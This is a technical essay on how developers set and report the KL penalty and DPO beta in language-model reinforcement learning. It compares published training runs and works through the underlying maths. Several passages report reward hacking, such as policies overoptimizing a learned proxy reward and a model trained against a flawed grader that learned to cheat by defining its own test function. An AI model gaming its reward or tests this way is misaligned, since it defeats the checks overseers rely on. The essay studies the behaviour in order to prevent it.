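Stiennon and colleagues explained why they used a KL penalty but not why they set its coefficient to 0.05 for both of their main models. Their experiment with human labelers covered a range of coefficients and could have supplied a reason. It went far past the point where quality fell, since they published sample summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. But they did not connect its results, which came from an earlier reward model, to the choice of 0.05.

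*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* describes a more systematic search for the settings that took less compute to test. The researchers tried at least seven learning rates for the supervised models and the reward models. They also trained each reward model from 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best. For reinforcement learning, they based the learning rates on a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, so trying seven KL penalty coefficients at that size would have taken about 2,240.

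Wu and colleagues wrote that the KL coefficient was "generally chosen in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence that they considered reasonable. In effect, they set a target for drift and used the coefficient to reach it. They didn't publish the range or explain what made it reasonable, so another team using the same coefficient of 0.02 can't check whether it produces the same amount of drift.

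The book project did use human ratings to choose a different setting, the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most probable words. Labelers rated the supervised models' summaries at several temperatures, and the best value was about 0.6 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for the 175-billion-parameter model. Testing temperatures takes much less computation than testing KL coefficients, because developers can change the temperature of a finished model, while each new coefficient needs its own training run.

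Wu and colleagues did little tuning of their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, because of the compute required, and this made a later failure harder to interpret. They first trained on summaries from the opening part of each book, then extended training to the whole book. The extension didn't improve the largest model, and a later version received worse ratings at every level of summary. They listed the lack of tuning as one possible cause, along with noisy comparisons and a poor mix of tasks, and could not rule out a bug or chance.

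*Rufus-Air* compares web-search training with and without a penalty. Entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty but only to 0.94 with a coefficient of 0.001. The share of held-out questions that the policy answered correctly rose in the run with the penalty, but the report gives no matching figure for the run without it. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty slowed the rise in entropy, but not that it improved the answers.

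The coding stage had no KL penalty for most of its length. When the team raised the maximum response length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, they added a penalty with a coefficient of one millionth as a safeguard. At that coefficient, a KL divergence of 1,000 nats lowers the reward by 0.001 points, so the penalty could hardly have influenced what the policy learned.

The team did not report the penalty coefficient for preference training, the stage in which they considered reward hacking a real risk, and they may have used no penalty at all. They described the reward model, an open one called Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and their tests of different prompt sets. One set hurt coding and instruction following until they filtered it. With another, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. In these tests the team checked the reward model against outside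 benchmarks, and they could have compared coefficients the same way.

During the preference run, the team tracked the policy's score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. The score came from the same reward model they were optimizing, so it was not an independent check. For the final checkpoint, they also reported win rates against an older GPT-4, judged independently by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model won 89.1% of comparisons on hard prompts, up from 83.1% before preference training, and 53.0% on creative writing, up from 38.6%.

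This is good evidence that the preference stage helped, but it doesn't show whether the team chose the best strength of optimization, because they reported these results for only one preference-trained checkpoint. On creative writing, the model still scored below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, another assistant built on the same base model. More optimization might have narrowed the gap, or the run might already have optimized too much.

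### Why the scale of the reward matters

The same KL coefficient can constrain a policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another, because it converts drift into a penalty in units of reward. With Stiennon and colleagues' coefficient of 0.05, a policy that drifts by 10 nats must gain at least 0.5 points of reward to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 0.5 points higher than another should win 62% of comparisons. With Wu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.02, the policy must gain only 0.2 points, which corresponds to winning 55%.

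That conversion assumes the reward model's confidence is accurate, but some reward models produce much larger score differences than human agreement would justify. The 73% agreement among the researchers on the Reddit project corresponds to a score difference of about 1. On the dataset that supplied the prompts for *Rufus-Air*'s preference training, the Skywork model gave chosen responses an average score of −4.23 and rejected ones −8.41, a difference of 4.18, which corresponds to a preference probability of 98.5%. If a difference of 1 on the Reddit project's scale means about as much as 4.18 on Skywork's, a coefficient of 0.05 on the Reddit scale would correspond to about 0.21 on Skywork's.

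The average difference also varied with the data. It was 4.98 on one of the team's other two candidate datasets and 6.65 on the other. So a coefficient that suits one set of prompts may be too weak or too strong for another, even with the same reward model.

Developers often modify the score before optimizing it. In preference training, the *Rufus-Air* team reduced the scores of overlong responses, but only when the original score was positive. The penalty therefore depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would normally leave the ideal policy unchanged, but here it would expose more responses to the length penalty. The team's description of this stage omits the penalty's size and the length at which it starts.

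The training algorithm can also rescale rewards. All the reinforcement learning in *Rufus-Air*'s web search and preference stages used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one response out of 16 succeeds and the other 15 fail equally badly. The successful response then gets a training signal of

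√( (16 − 1)(16 − 1) / (1 × 16) ) = 3.75

whether its reward is higher than the others' by 1.0 or by 0.1.

Doubling every reward is usually equivalent to halving the KL coefficient β, but it has no effect if the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation and applies the KL penalty separately. β then determines how heavily drift is penalized relative to the spread of rewards within each group. When all the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, the algorithm magnifies the small differences between them, which may be only noise, without increasing the KL penalty to match.

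The *Rufus-Air* team dropped the division for web search because their grader was noisy. In a test where only this setting differed, the version without the division did better at every matched evaluation. Its success rate on held-out questions rose from 55.8% to 64.8%, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the standard version. To interpret a coefficient from a GRPO run, readers therefore need to know which version the developers used.

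### Why the length of responses matters

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates one at a time. The KL penalty is also summed over tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply the penalty at each token but add the reward model's score only once, at the end. A longer response therefore accumulates a larger penalty without receiving a larger reward.

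The table below assumes that a policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token. It uses the maximum lengths of a Reddit summary, a book summary at the highest levels, and a response in *Rufus-Air*'s preference training.

| Response length (tokens) | Total KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.48 | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| 384 | 3.84 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 15 | 0.3 |

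At β = 0.05, the penalty is a negligible 0.024 points for the short summary but would outweigh almost any reward for the longest response. For the longest response to receive the same 0.024-point penalty, β would have to be 0.00008. Recent coefficients can therefore be much smaller than those from 2020 without allowing more drift per token.

Length can also matter within a single project. Wu and colleagues trained one model to write summaries of up to 128 tokens at the lowest level and up to 384 at the higher levels. If all levels share one coefficient and the penalty is summed over tokens, a 384-token summary incurs three times the penalty of a 128-token summary with the same drift per token. Some code may instead average the penalty over the tokens. For a 48-token summary, a coefficient of 0.05 on the average is equivalent to about 0.001 on the sum.

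### Why the reference policy and the length of the run matter

Two runs with the same coefficient can also penalize drift from different starting models. Wu and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons and trained new policies. They considered starting each round from the previous reinforcement-learning policy and measuring KL divergence from it. But reinforcement learning seemed to make the model's writing less varied, and at one point the model strongly favored summaries that began with "[X] reflects". With such a policy as the reference, the penalty would have helped preserve that pattern, so they went back to the latest supervised model each time.

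In its web search stage, *Rufus-Air* penalized drift from the model that entered that stage, which had already been through five stages of reinforcement learning. A penalty of this kind preserves what the model learned in earlier stages, but the model could still end up far from the original supervised model because small changes in each stage can add up.

The coefficient also sets only a loose upper limit on drift. Suppose training leaves the policy with a higher penalized score than the reference policy had. The increase in average reward must then be at least β times the KL divergence, so

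KL divergence ≤ increase in average reward / β

If the average reward rises by 2 points, the KL penalty allows a divergence of up to 40 nats at a coefficient of 0.05, 100 nats at 0.02 and 200 nats at 0.01. All three limits are well above the roughly 10 nats at which OpenAI typically saw quality begin to fall. In the web search stage, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a coefficient of 0.001 allows about 1,000 nats for each point of improvement. How far a policy diverges within these limits depends largely on the learning rate and the number of updates.

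| Training run | Learning rate | Responses generated | Reason for the stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.000015 at the start | 1 million | Not stated |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7 billion parameters | 0.000007 at the start | 1 million | Not stated |
| Wu and colleagues | From sweeps, values not stated | 150,000 for most of the project, at most 200,000 | Not stated |
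| *Rufus-Air*, coding | 0.000001 | About 230,000 | Score on a coding benchmark peaked |
| *Rufus-Air*, web search | 0.000003 | About 20,000 | Not stated |
| *Rufus-Air*, preference training | 0.000001 | About 110,000 | Not stated |

The response counts for *Rufus-Air* are the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. They understate how much the runs differed, because the projects also made different numbers of updates per batch. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model generated 512 responses at a time and trained on each batch four times, for at least 7,800 updates in total. *Rufus-Air*'s preference training made two updates per batch and produced its final checkpoint at iteration 29, after about 58 updates. Its learning rate was one-fifteenth of the starting rate for Stiennon and colleagues' smaller model.

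So *Rufus-Air*'s preference training might have moved the policy less than the older run did with a coefficient of 0.05, even though it had no KL penalty. The models and algorithms differ too much to tell without knowing the KL divergence at the end of each run.

A measured KL divergence describes the policy only at the sampling temperature used for the measurement. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature zero in their final human evaluations, so each model always picked its most probable next token. This produces a much narrower set of responses than sampling at temperature 1, the usual setting during training. Labelers' judgments of these responses therefore reflect the combined effect of the KL coefficient and the temperature.

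### Why developers leave settings untested or unreported

The reports support three explanations. One is cost, which Wu and colleagues gave as their reason for doing little tuning of the largest model. Cost was still a constraint in 2026, when the *Rufus-Air* team had a fixed computing budget and its technical lead had to decide which tests were worth running. In the coding-agent stage, the team trained the model for as long as the available computing power allowed, not until it stopped improving. But preference training ran on nine machines, compared with 32 for the earlier coding stage, so testing a few coefficients there may have taken less computing power than in other stages.

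Developers also inherit settings from earlier projects. Wu and colleagues took most of their training settings from the Reddit project. For reinforcement learning, they mainly adjusted the learning rate and the KL coefficient, which they set to 0.02 instead of the Reddit project's 0.05. They did not publish a comparison of the two KL values.

Finally, developers choose which settings to report. The *Rufus-Air* team wrote that they reported "the few choices that actually mattered in practice" instead of every setting. That makes a long report easier to use, but readers can't tell why the penalty coefficient is missing. The team may have tested several values and found little difference, used no penalty, or kept a default without testing it. The first would be evidence that the coefficient matters little in a short run, but the other two would provide no evidence about which value is best.

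## Choosing the KL coefficient in reinforcement learning

A developer who uses a KL penalty can fix the coefficient β and accept whatever drift results, or choose a target for the drift and adjust β during training to reach it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project with GPT-2, did both. It fixed β at 0.1 for summarizing news articles and at 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. For two tasks in which the model continued a story in a given style, it set targets of 10 nats for happy text and 6 nats for vivid description.

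Some practitioners set a target KL divergence instead of a fixed β because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare.

### Adjusting β to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues' controller compares the measured KL divergence with the target and changes β in proportion to the relative error:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

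new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.1 and the policy has drifted 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the next measurement is 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1% to 0.103.

Because of the limit, β changes by at most 2% per update and needs about 35 updates to double. This was not a problem for the 2019 style runs, which had nearly 2,000 batches, but recent runs can be much shorter. In the 29 iterations behind *Rufus-Air*'s final checkpoint, this controller could have raised β by at most 78% or lowered it by at most 44%. In a run that short, the starting value of β matters almost as much as it would without a controller.

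The controller can also weaken the penalty too much early in training. The policy begins at a KL divergence of zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot the target before β recovers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run consistent with this, using an adaptive controller with β starting at 0.05. The reward began to fall in the middle of training because the policy had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

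A controller that adjusts the KL coefficient during training doesn't guarantee the target KL divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used one and searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, but still had to discard runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20. The paper reports that larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

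Most developers have since gone back to a fixed coefficient. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own code with five earlier open-source projects, only one of which used an adaptive controller. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that the widely used TRL library has deleted its controller and that the open-instruct library uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

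Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a tutorial for the company's training service, also calls 0.05 a good starting point, although the service's default is 0. It gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range and advises users to adjust the settings "based on reward curves". That advice is risky with a learned reward model because proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization. A developer who follows it will tend to lower β whenever the penalty restrains that rise as intended.

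### What a coefficient means in an idealized case

A simple calculation shows how much drift a given β allows. Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt have rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so the density of its rewards is proportional to

exp( −(r − μ)² / (2σ²) + r/β )

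Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². Since the new policy reweights responses only by their reward, the same figure holds for the policies themselves:

KL = σ² / (2β²)

The table uses σ = 1.

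| KL coefficient (β) | Gain in average reward | KL divergence of the ideal policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.224 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 |

The policies in the bottom rows could not exist. At β = 0.02, the average response would have to score 50 standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and no real reward distribution stays normal that far out. The rows still show how weak such a coefficient is. At 10 nats, the ideal policy would gain about 0.22 points of reward from the next nat of drift, while the penalty subtracts only 0.02. Training will usually end long before the gain falls to that level, so the penalty may never limit the drift.

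A policy trained in practice gains less reward per nat of KL divergence than the ideal policy, so the penalty starts to limit training somewhat earlier than the formula implies. Ziegler and colleagues measured this difference on a task with a known reward. They estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, PPO was still well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

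Solving the formula for β gives σ/√(2K) for a KL budget of K nats, or 0.22σ for 10 nats. Developers can compare their coefficient with this value to check whether it could keep the policy near the budget on its own. If their coefficient is ten times smaller, the other settings have to limit the KL divergence.

### Measuring the scale of the reward

The formula requires σ, which a developer can fix most simply by normalizing the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference policy's responses, so their coefficients of 0.1 and 0.03 correspond to ideal KL divergences of about 50 and 560 nats if the scores are normally distributed.

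Normalizing rewards to unit variance usually doesn't make σ equal to 1, because σ in the formula is the spread among responses to the same prompt, and developers usually normalize over all prompts together. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the model writes, and the policy can't exploit that part of the variation. If these differences between prompts make up half of the total variance, a coefficient of 0.5 allows 1 nat of KL divergence instead of 2.

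Ivison and colleagues did not normalize rewards and found PPO "quite robust" to differences in reward models' output ranges. However, with one of their reward models, performance dropped a lot as they reduced the KL coefficient β. Reducing β is mathematically the same as enlarging the rewards, so a large enough increase in that model's reward scale should have hurt performance similarly.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

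Developers can apply the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so PPO maximized r − β · log(π/π_ref). PPO then uses this combined reward to compute each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the token was than expected. Many GRPO implementations instead compute advantages from the reward alone and add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. Open-instruct also puts its penalty in the loss.

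Where the KL penalty is applied affects what the coefficient β means when the algorithm rescales its training signal. If the penalty is part of the reward, rescaling the advantages scales the reward and the penalty equally, so their ratio stays the same. If the penalty is in the loss and the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation s, the policy in effect maximizes r/s − β · KL. This is equivalent to maximizing r − β · s · KL for each prompt, so the coefficient in the original reward units is β · s, which varies between prompts. With β = 0.05, that coefficient is 0.1 on a prompt where s is 2 and 0.005 on a prompt where s is 0.1.

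Where the KL penalty is applied also affects which tokens it penalizes. An early word can lead into a passage where the policy has drifted far from the reference. A penalty in the reward counts that later drift against the early word, while a penalty in the loss usually acts on each token separately. Thinking Machines instead adjusts the advantages directly, raising a token's advantage if the policy has drifted less on it than on the average token and lowering it if the policy has drifted more.

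Some implementations also cap the log-ratio, because a few responses with extreme values can destabilize training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyzes a cap at ±τ. A lower cap reduces sampling noise, which the paper bounds in proportion to 1 + 2βτ, but it also introduces an error that more data cannot remove. With a cap of 10 nats, a response whose log-ratio is 30 gets the same penalty as one at 10, so the penalty stops discouraging further drift in the responses that have drifted most. Reporting β without the cap can therefore make the penalty look stronger than it was.

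### Replacing the reference policy

Developers who train in several rounds have to decide whether to keep measuring drift from the original model or to make each round's result the next reference policy. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the second option with a fixed coefficient. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its ideal solution, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds the policy is therefore proportional to

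π_ref · exp( m · r/β )

which is the ideal policy for a single run with the coefficient β/m. In the normal case, the distance from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, every round reports a modest 2 nats, but after five rounds the policy is 50 nats from where it started.

Replacing the reference policy each round removes the limit on total drift, even though the KL divergence logged in each round looks the same. This is reasonable if the developer also retrains the reward model as the policy changes, as Ackermann and colleagues did. If the reward model stays the same, replacing the reference amounts to lowering β every round.

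### What tests of different coefficients found

The most direct evidence comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), because human labelers rated the overall quality of responses from policies trained with different KL coefficients. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02, a range that includes the coefficient the project chose.

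If the rewards had a standard deviation near 1, the ideal policy at a coefficient of 2 would be only about an eighth of a nat from the reference policy. Training would then have changed very little, which would explain the poor result. The result at 0 shows that a run of that length needed some limit, but a limit other than a penalty might also have worked. The best range was measured with one reward model of 6 billion parameters and runs of 256,000 responses, so it may differ in other setups.

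Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would stop the model from getting worse at standard language benchmarks, such as answering questions about a passage. Even a coefficient of 2.0, 100 times the default, did not prevent the decline, and the reward on validation prompts fell considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better, and they concluded that this data was critical for keeping the model's earlier abilities. Falling benchmark scores therefore don't necessarily mean that β is too low.

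Ivison and colleagues tested whether the best KL coefficient depends on the reward model. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average benchmark performance dropped sharply as the coefficient fell. With the larger one, performance held up better and was best at a lower coefficient, so they used 0.0325 for the larger model and 0.05 for the smaller. They took this as a sign that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, which agrees with the scaling results of Gao and colleagues.

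Differences in reward scale could explain part of the result. Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the rewards, so the larger model's scores may have had a smaller spread. If their standard deviation was 35% smaller, the best β would move from 0.05 to 0.0325 even if both models were equally robust. Reporting each model's standard deviation would settle this.

The best coefficient also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses, the policy did best at the lowest coefficient, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval 2 measured nearly the same thing as the reward models. A developer who chose the coefficient by that benchmark alone would have concluded that the penalty was unnecessary.

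Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did normalize in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. To make reward models harder to fool, they altered responses during training, for example with misspellings, swapped words or unrelated sentences, and penalized the reward model whenever the altered version scored higher. They trained Llama models against the ordinary and the hardened reward models with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against the hardened models tended to drift less per token.

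The normal formula would predict equal drift, because the researchers had given all the reward models' scores the same spread over the starting model's responses. The difference in drift probably comes from responses that the starting model rarely writes, to which an ordinary reward model gives undeservedly high scores. β and σ together don't determine the drift, so a developer has to measure it.

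The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8-billion-parameter policies on difficult user requests.

| Policy and opponent | Won and lost at β = 0.01 | Won and lost at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, against no preference training | 55.5% and 39.2% | 52.5% and 40.3% |
| Strongly hardened reward model, against no preference training | 57.7% and 37.3% | 55.1% and 37.1% |
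| Strongly hardened against ordinary reward model | 46.5% and 42.5% | 45.8% and 38.9% |

Hardening helped at both coefficients. The lower coefficient also gave a wider margin over the untrained model with either reward model, so these runs had probably not passed the point where the judge's ratings peak. Tamber and colleagues tried only two values, which is too few to locate the best one.

### Whether the penalty does more than stopping early

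If a KL penalty only keeps the policy from drifting too far, a developer could leave it out and stop training sooner. Gao and colleagues tested this with several penalty coefficients, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as runs without one, but leveled off at an earlier point on it.

At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy rewards but no measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The penalty apparently discouraged changes to the policy that earned no reward, so more of the remaining change raised the proxy reward, as much by exploiting the proxy's errors as by real improvement. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments for this reason, but they cautioned that the result could be particularly sensitive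 to hyperparameters.

There is a theoretical reason to expect early stopping to act like a KL penalty. PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which resembles replacing the reference policy at every step. By the calculation for repeated rounds, many small ideal updates of this kind pass through policies proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r), where t grows as training continues. These are the ideal policies for a KL coefficient of 1/t. Under these assumptions, stopping an unpenalized run at time t produces the same policy as fully training a penalized one with β = 1/t.

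Actual training departs from this because updates come from small samples, changing one response's probability also changes others, and noise can move the policy in directions that don't increase reward. Even a very weak penalty counteracts that drift. This may explain a result in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, while a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented the collapse. Stopping early could have saved a checkpoint from before the collapse, but not the progress that the stable run made afterwards. The authors suggest that their type of problem may be unusual, since other groups had recommended removing the penalty.

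InstructGPT's poor ratings without a KL penalty don't disprove Gao and colleagues' findings, because the tests compared coefficients at a fixed training length, and an unpenalized run that ended sooner might have done equally well. A decisive test would have to compare true quality at the same KL divergence.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. A standard KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 eliminated the cheating but also most of the benefit of training. Under the system prompt used in training, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4% without the penalty, but only to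 40.7% with it.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the same weight but measured drift under the model's default prompt instead of the one used in training. Cheating stayed at or below 0.2%, and accuracy reached 44.2%. A penalty can therefore change what a policy learns as well as how far it moves, depending on which prompt the developer uses to measure drift. The accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though the drop in cheating is not. They did not compare either penalty with early stopping, and their reward came from a program, not a learned model.

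The evidence so far suggests that a standard KL penalty mainly offers convenience and stability. With a penalty strong enough to constrain the policy, quality levels off, so the developer doesn't have to stop the run at the right moment. Without one, the developer has to measure true quality regularly to know when to stop. Neither the penalty nor early stopping corrects the reward model's errors.

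### Why some recipes in 2026 drop the penalty

Several developers have recently set β to zero. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty from their Chinese open-weight model to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses β = 0 in its open recipe for models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Lambert, a coauthor, says they chose this because a small penalty lowered the reward in their tests, although it made collapses in training less severe.

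*Tmax* still limits drift, but measures it from the model that generated the response instead of the original model. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the training policy may have changed since a long response began. These mismatches build up over many turns, and Lambert reports that instability increased in conversations with more than 10 model turns and was absent below 5. The training algorithm therefore ignores tokens for which the two probabilities differ too much. This keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

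The *Tmax* team also had an outside check on the result, a benchmark of terminal tasks. They trained for 500 steps, tested the model on the benchmark every 100 steps, and reported the highest-scoring checkpoint. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 65.6%. Reporting the best checkpoint protected the result against a collapse late in training, which happened with some of the other datasets they tried.

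The case for β = 0 is much weaker with a learned reward, because a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. A correct unit test gives the right verdict however unusual the program is. Tang and colleagues proved that the average error of a learned reward on the current policy's responses is at most

C · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

where C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. If the training responses came from the reference policy and rewards follow the normal case above, C works out to exp(KL). A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be off by up to 0.07 on average at 2 nats. At 5 nats the bound exceeds the whole scale and guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and OpenAI's policies typically kept improving up to about 10 nats. But for a check that makes no errors,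 the bound is zero at any distance.

A lower reward also means something different when the reward is learned. In *Tmax*, it meant that the model completed fewer tasks, so the penalty hurt performance. With a learned reward model, a penalty that prevents overoptimization will also lower the proxy reward. A developer who repeated the *Tmax* comparison and looked only at the reward would reject the penalty even when it improved the responses.

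Even for verifiable rewards, the argument depends on the quality of the check, and many automatic checks are poor. A language model reviewed the *Tmax* team's generated tasks and flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. The team repaired or dropped the faulty tasks, then trained without a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that the objective at β = 0 contains no reference to the original model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting other abilities.

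## Choosing the strength of direct preference optimization

DPO has no explicit KL penalty, so developers control how strongly it optimizes through DPO β, the learning rate and the amount of training. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( DPO β · Δ )

Δ = log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The margin Δ, in nats, measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy.

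### The usual reading of DPO β

Most developers treat DPO β as the strength of a KL penalty, so a smaller value allows more drift from the reference model. For example, if labelers compared the same two responses many times and chose the first 73% of the time, the average loss would be lowest when DPO β · Δ = 1. The margin Δ would then be 10 nats at a DPO β of 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual advice that a large value can limit improvement and a small one can let the model degrade.

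*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts DPO β for each preference pair. The method uses outputs that training already computes to estimate how well a policy trained with a slightly lower or higher β would separate the two responses. It lowers β for a pair if separation improves steadily as β falls, and raises it if separation improves as β rises. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The method beat ordinary DPO on general chatbot benchmarks.

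Most datasets contain only one label per pair, and then the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Widening the margin always lowers it, whatever the value of DPO β. What limits the margin in practice is that the push toward a wider one weakens, or that training ends. The size of that push is the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ:

push = DPO β · σ(−DPO β · Δ)

The σ term in the DPO gradient starts at 0.5. At a margin of 30 nats, it has fallen to 0.05 if DPO β is 0.1, but only to 0.43 if DPO β is 0.01. A smaller DPO β therefore permits more drift, because the σ term shrinks less as the margin grows. But DPO β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a smaller value slows training.

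### Why a smaller value can produce less drift

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, worked out what happens when these two effects compete at a fixed learning rate. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the push equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

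Δ = log(DPO β/τ − 1) / DPO β

If DPO β is below 2τ, the training signal is too weak from the first step to move the policy. The margin is widest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values.

Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with human preference data from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies each gradient by the learning rate.

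| DPO β | KL divergence per token (nats) | Average margin Δ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Lowering DPO β from 0.01 to 0.002 increased KL divergence, but lowering it to 0.0005 brought divergence below its level at 0.01. Values of 0.002 and 0.005 gave almost the same divergence. A developer who tried only two values could therefore misjudge how β affects drift. The drift was also large. At 0.83 nats per token, a 200-token response accumulates 166 nats, far more than the 10 or so at which OpenAI typically saw quality begin to fall in reinforcement learning.

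The formula roughly matches the shape of the curve, but Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same runs, so the agreement isn't an independent test. With τ at about 0.0006, training at a DPO β of 0.001 should not have changed the policy, yet it drifted by 0.35 nats per token. The formula also describes a single idealized pair, and the measured average margins were only about a third as large as it predicts.

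Most developers train with AdamW instead of SGD, and AdamW cancels most of the effect. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves the updates almost unchanged. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in the divisor, normally 0.00000001, outweighs them. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this constant halves the updates at a DPO β of about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on one dataset, and about 0.00001 for a different model on another. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 is at least roughly a thousand times higher. In AdamW runs, the policy hardly changed at a β of 0.000001 and below but learned normally at 0.001. All the experiments trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full model, on models with at most 4 billion parameters.

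For AdamW in the usual range, the usual reading is mostly right about the direction of the effect but can mislead about its size. If a run ends with margins around 10 nats, the σ term at that point is 0.27 for a DPO β of 0.1, 0.475 for 0.01 and 0.4975 for 0.001. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 makes almost no difference because training pushes on every pair at nearly full strength with either value, and the learning rate and number of updates determine how far the policy moves.

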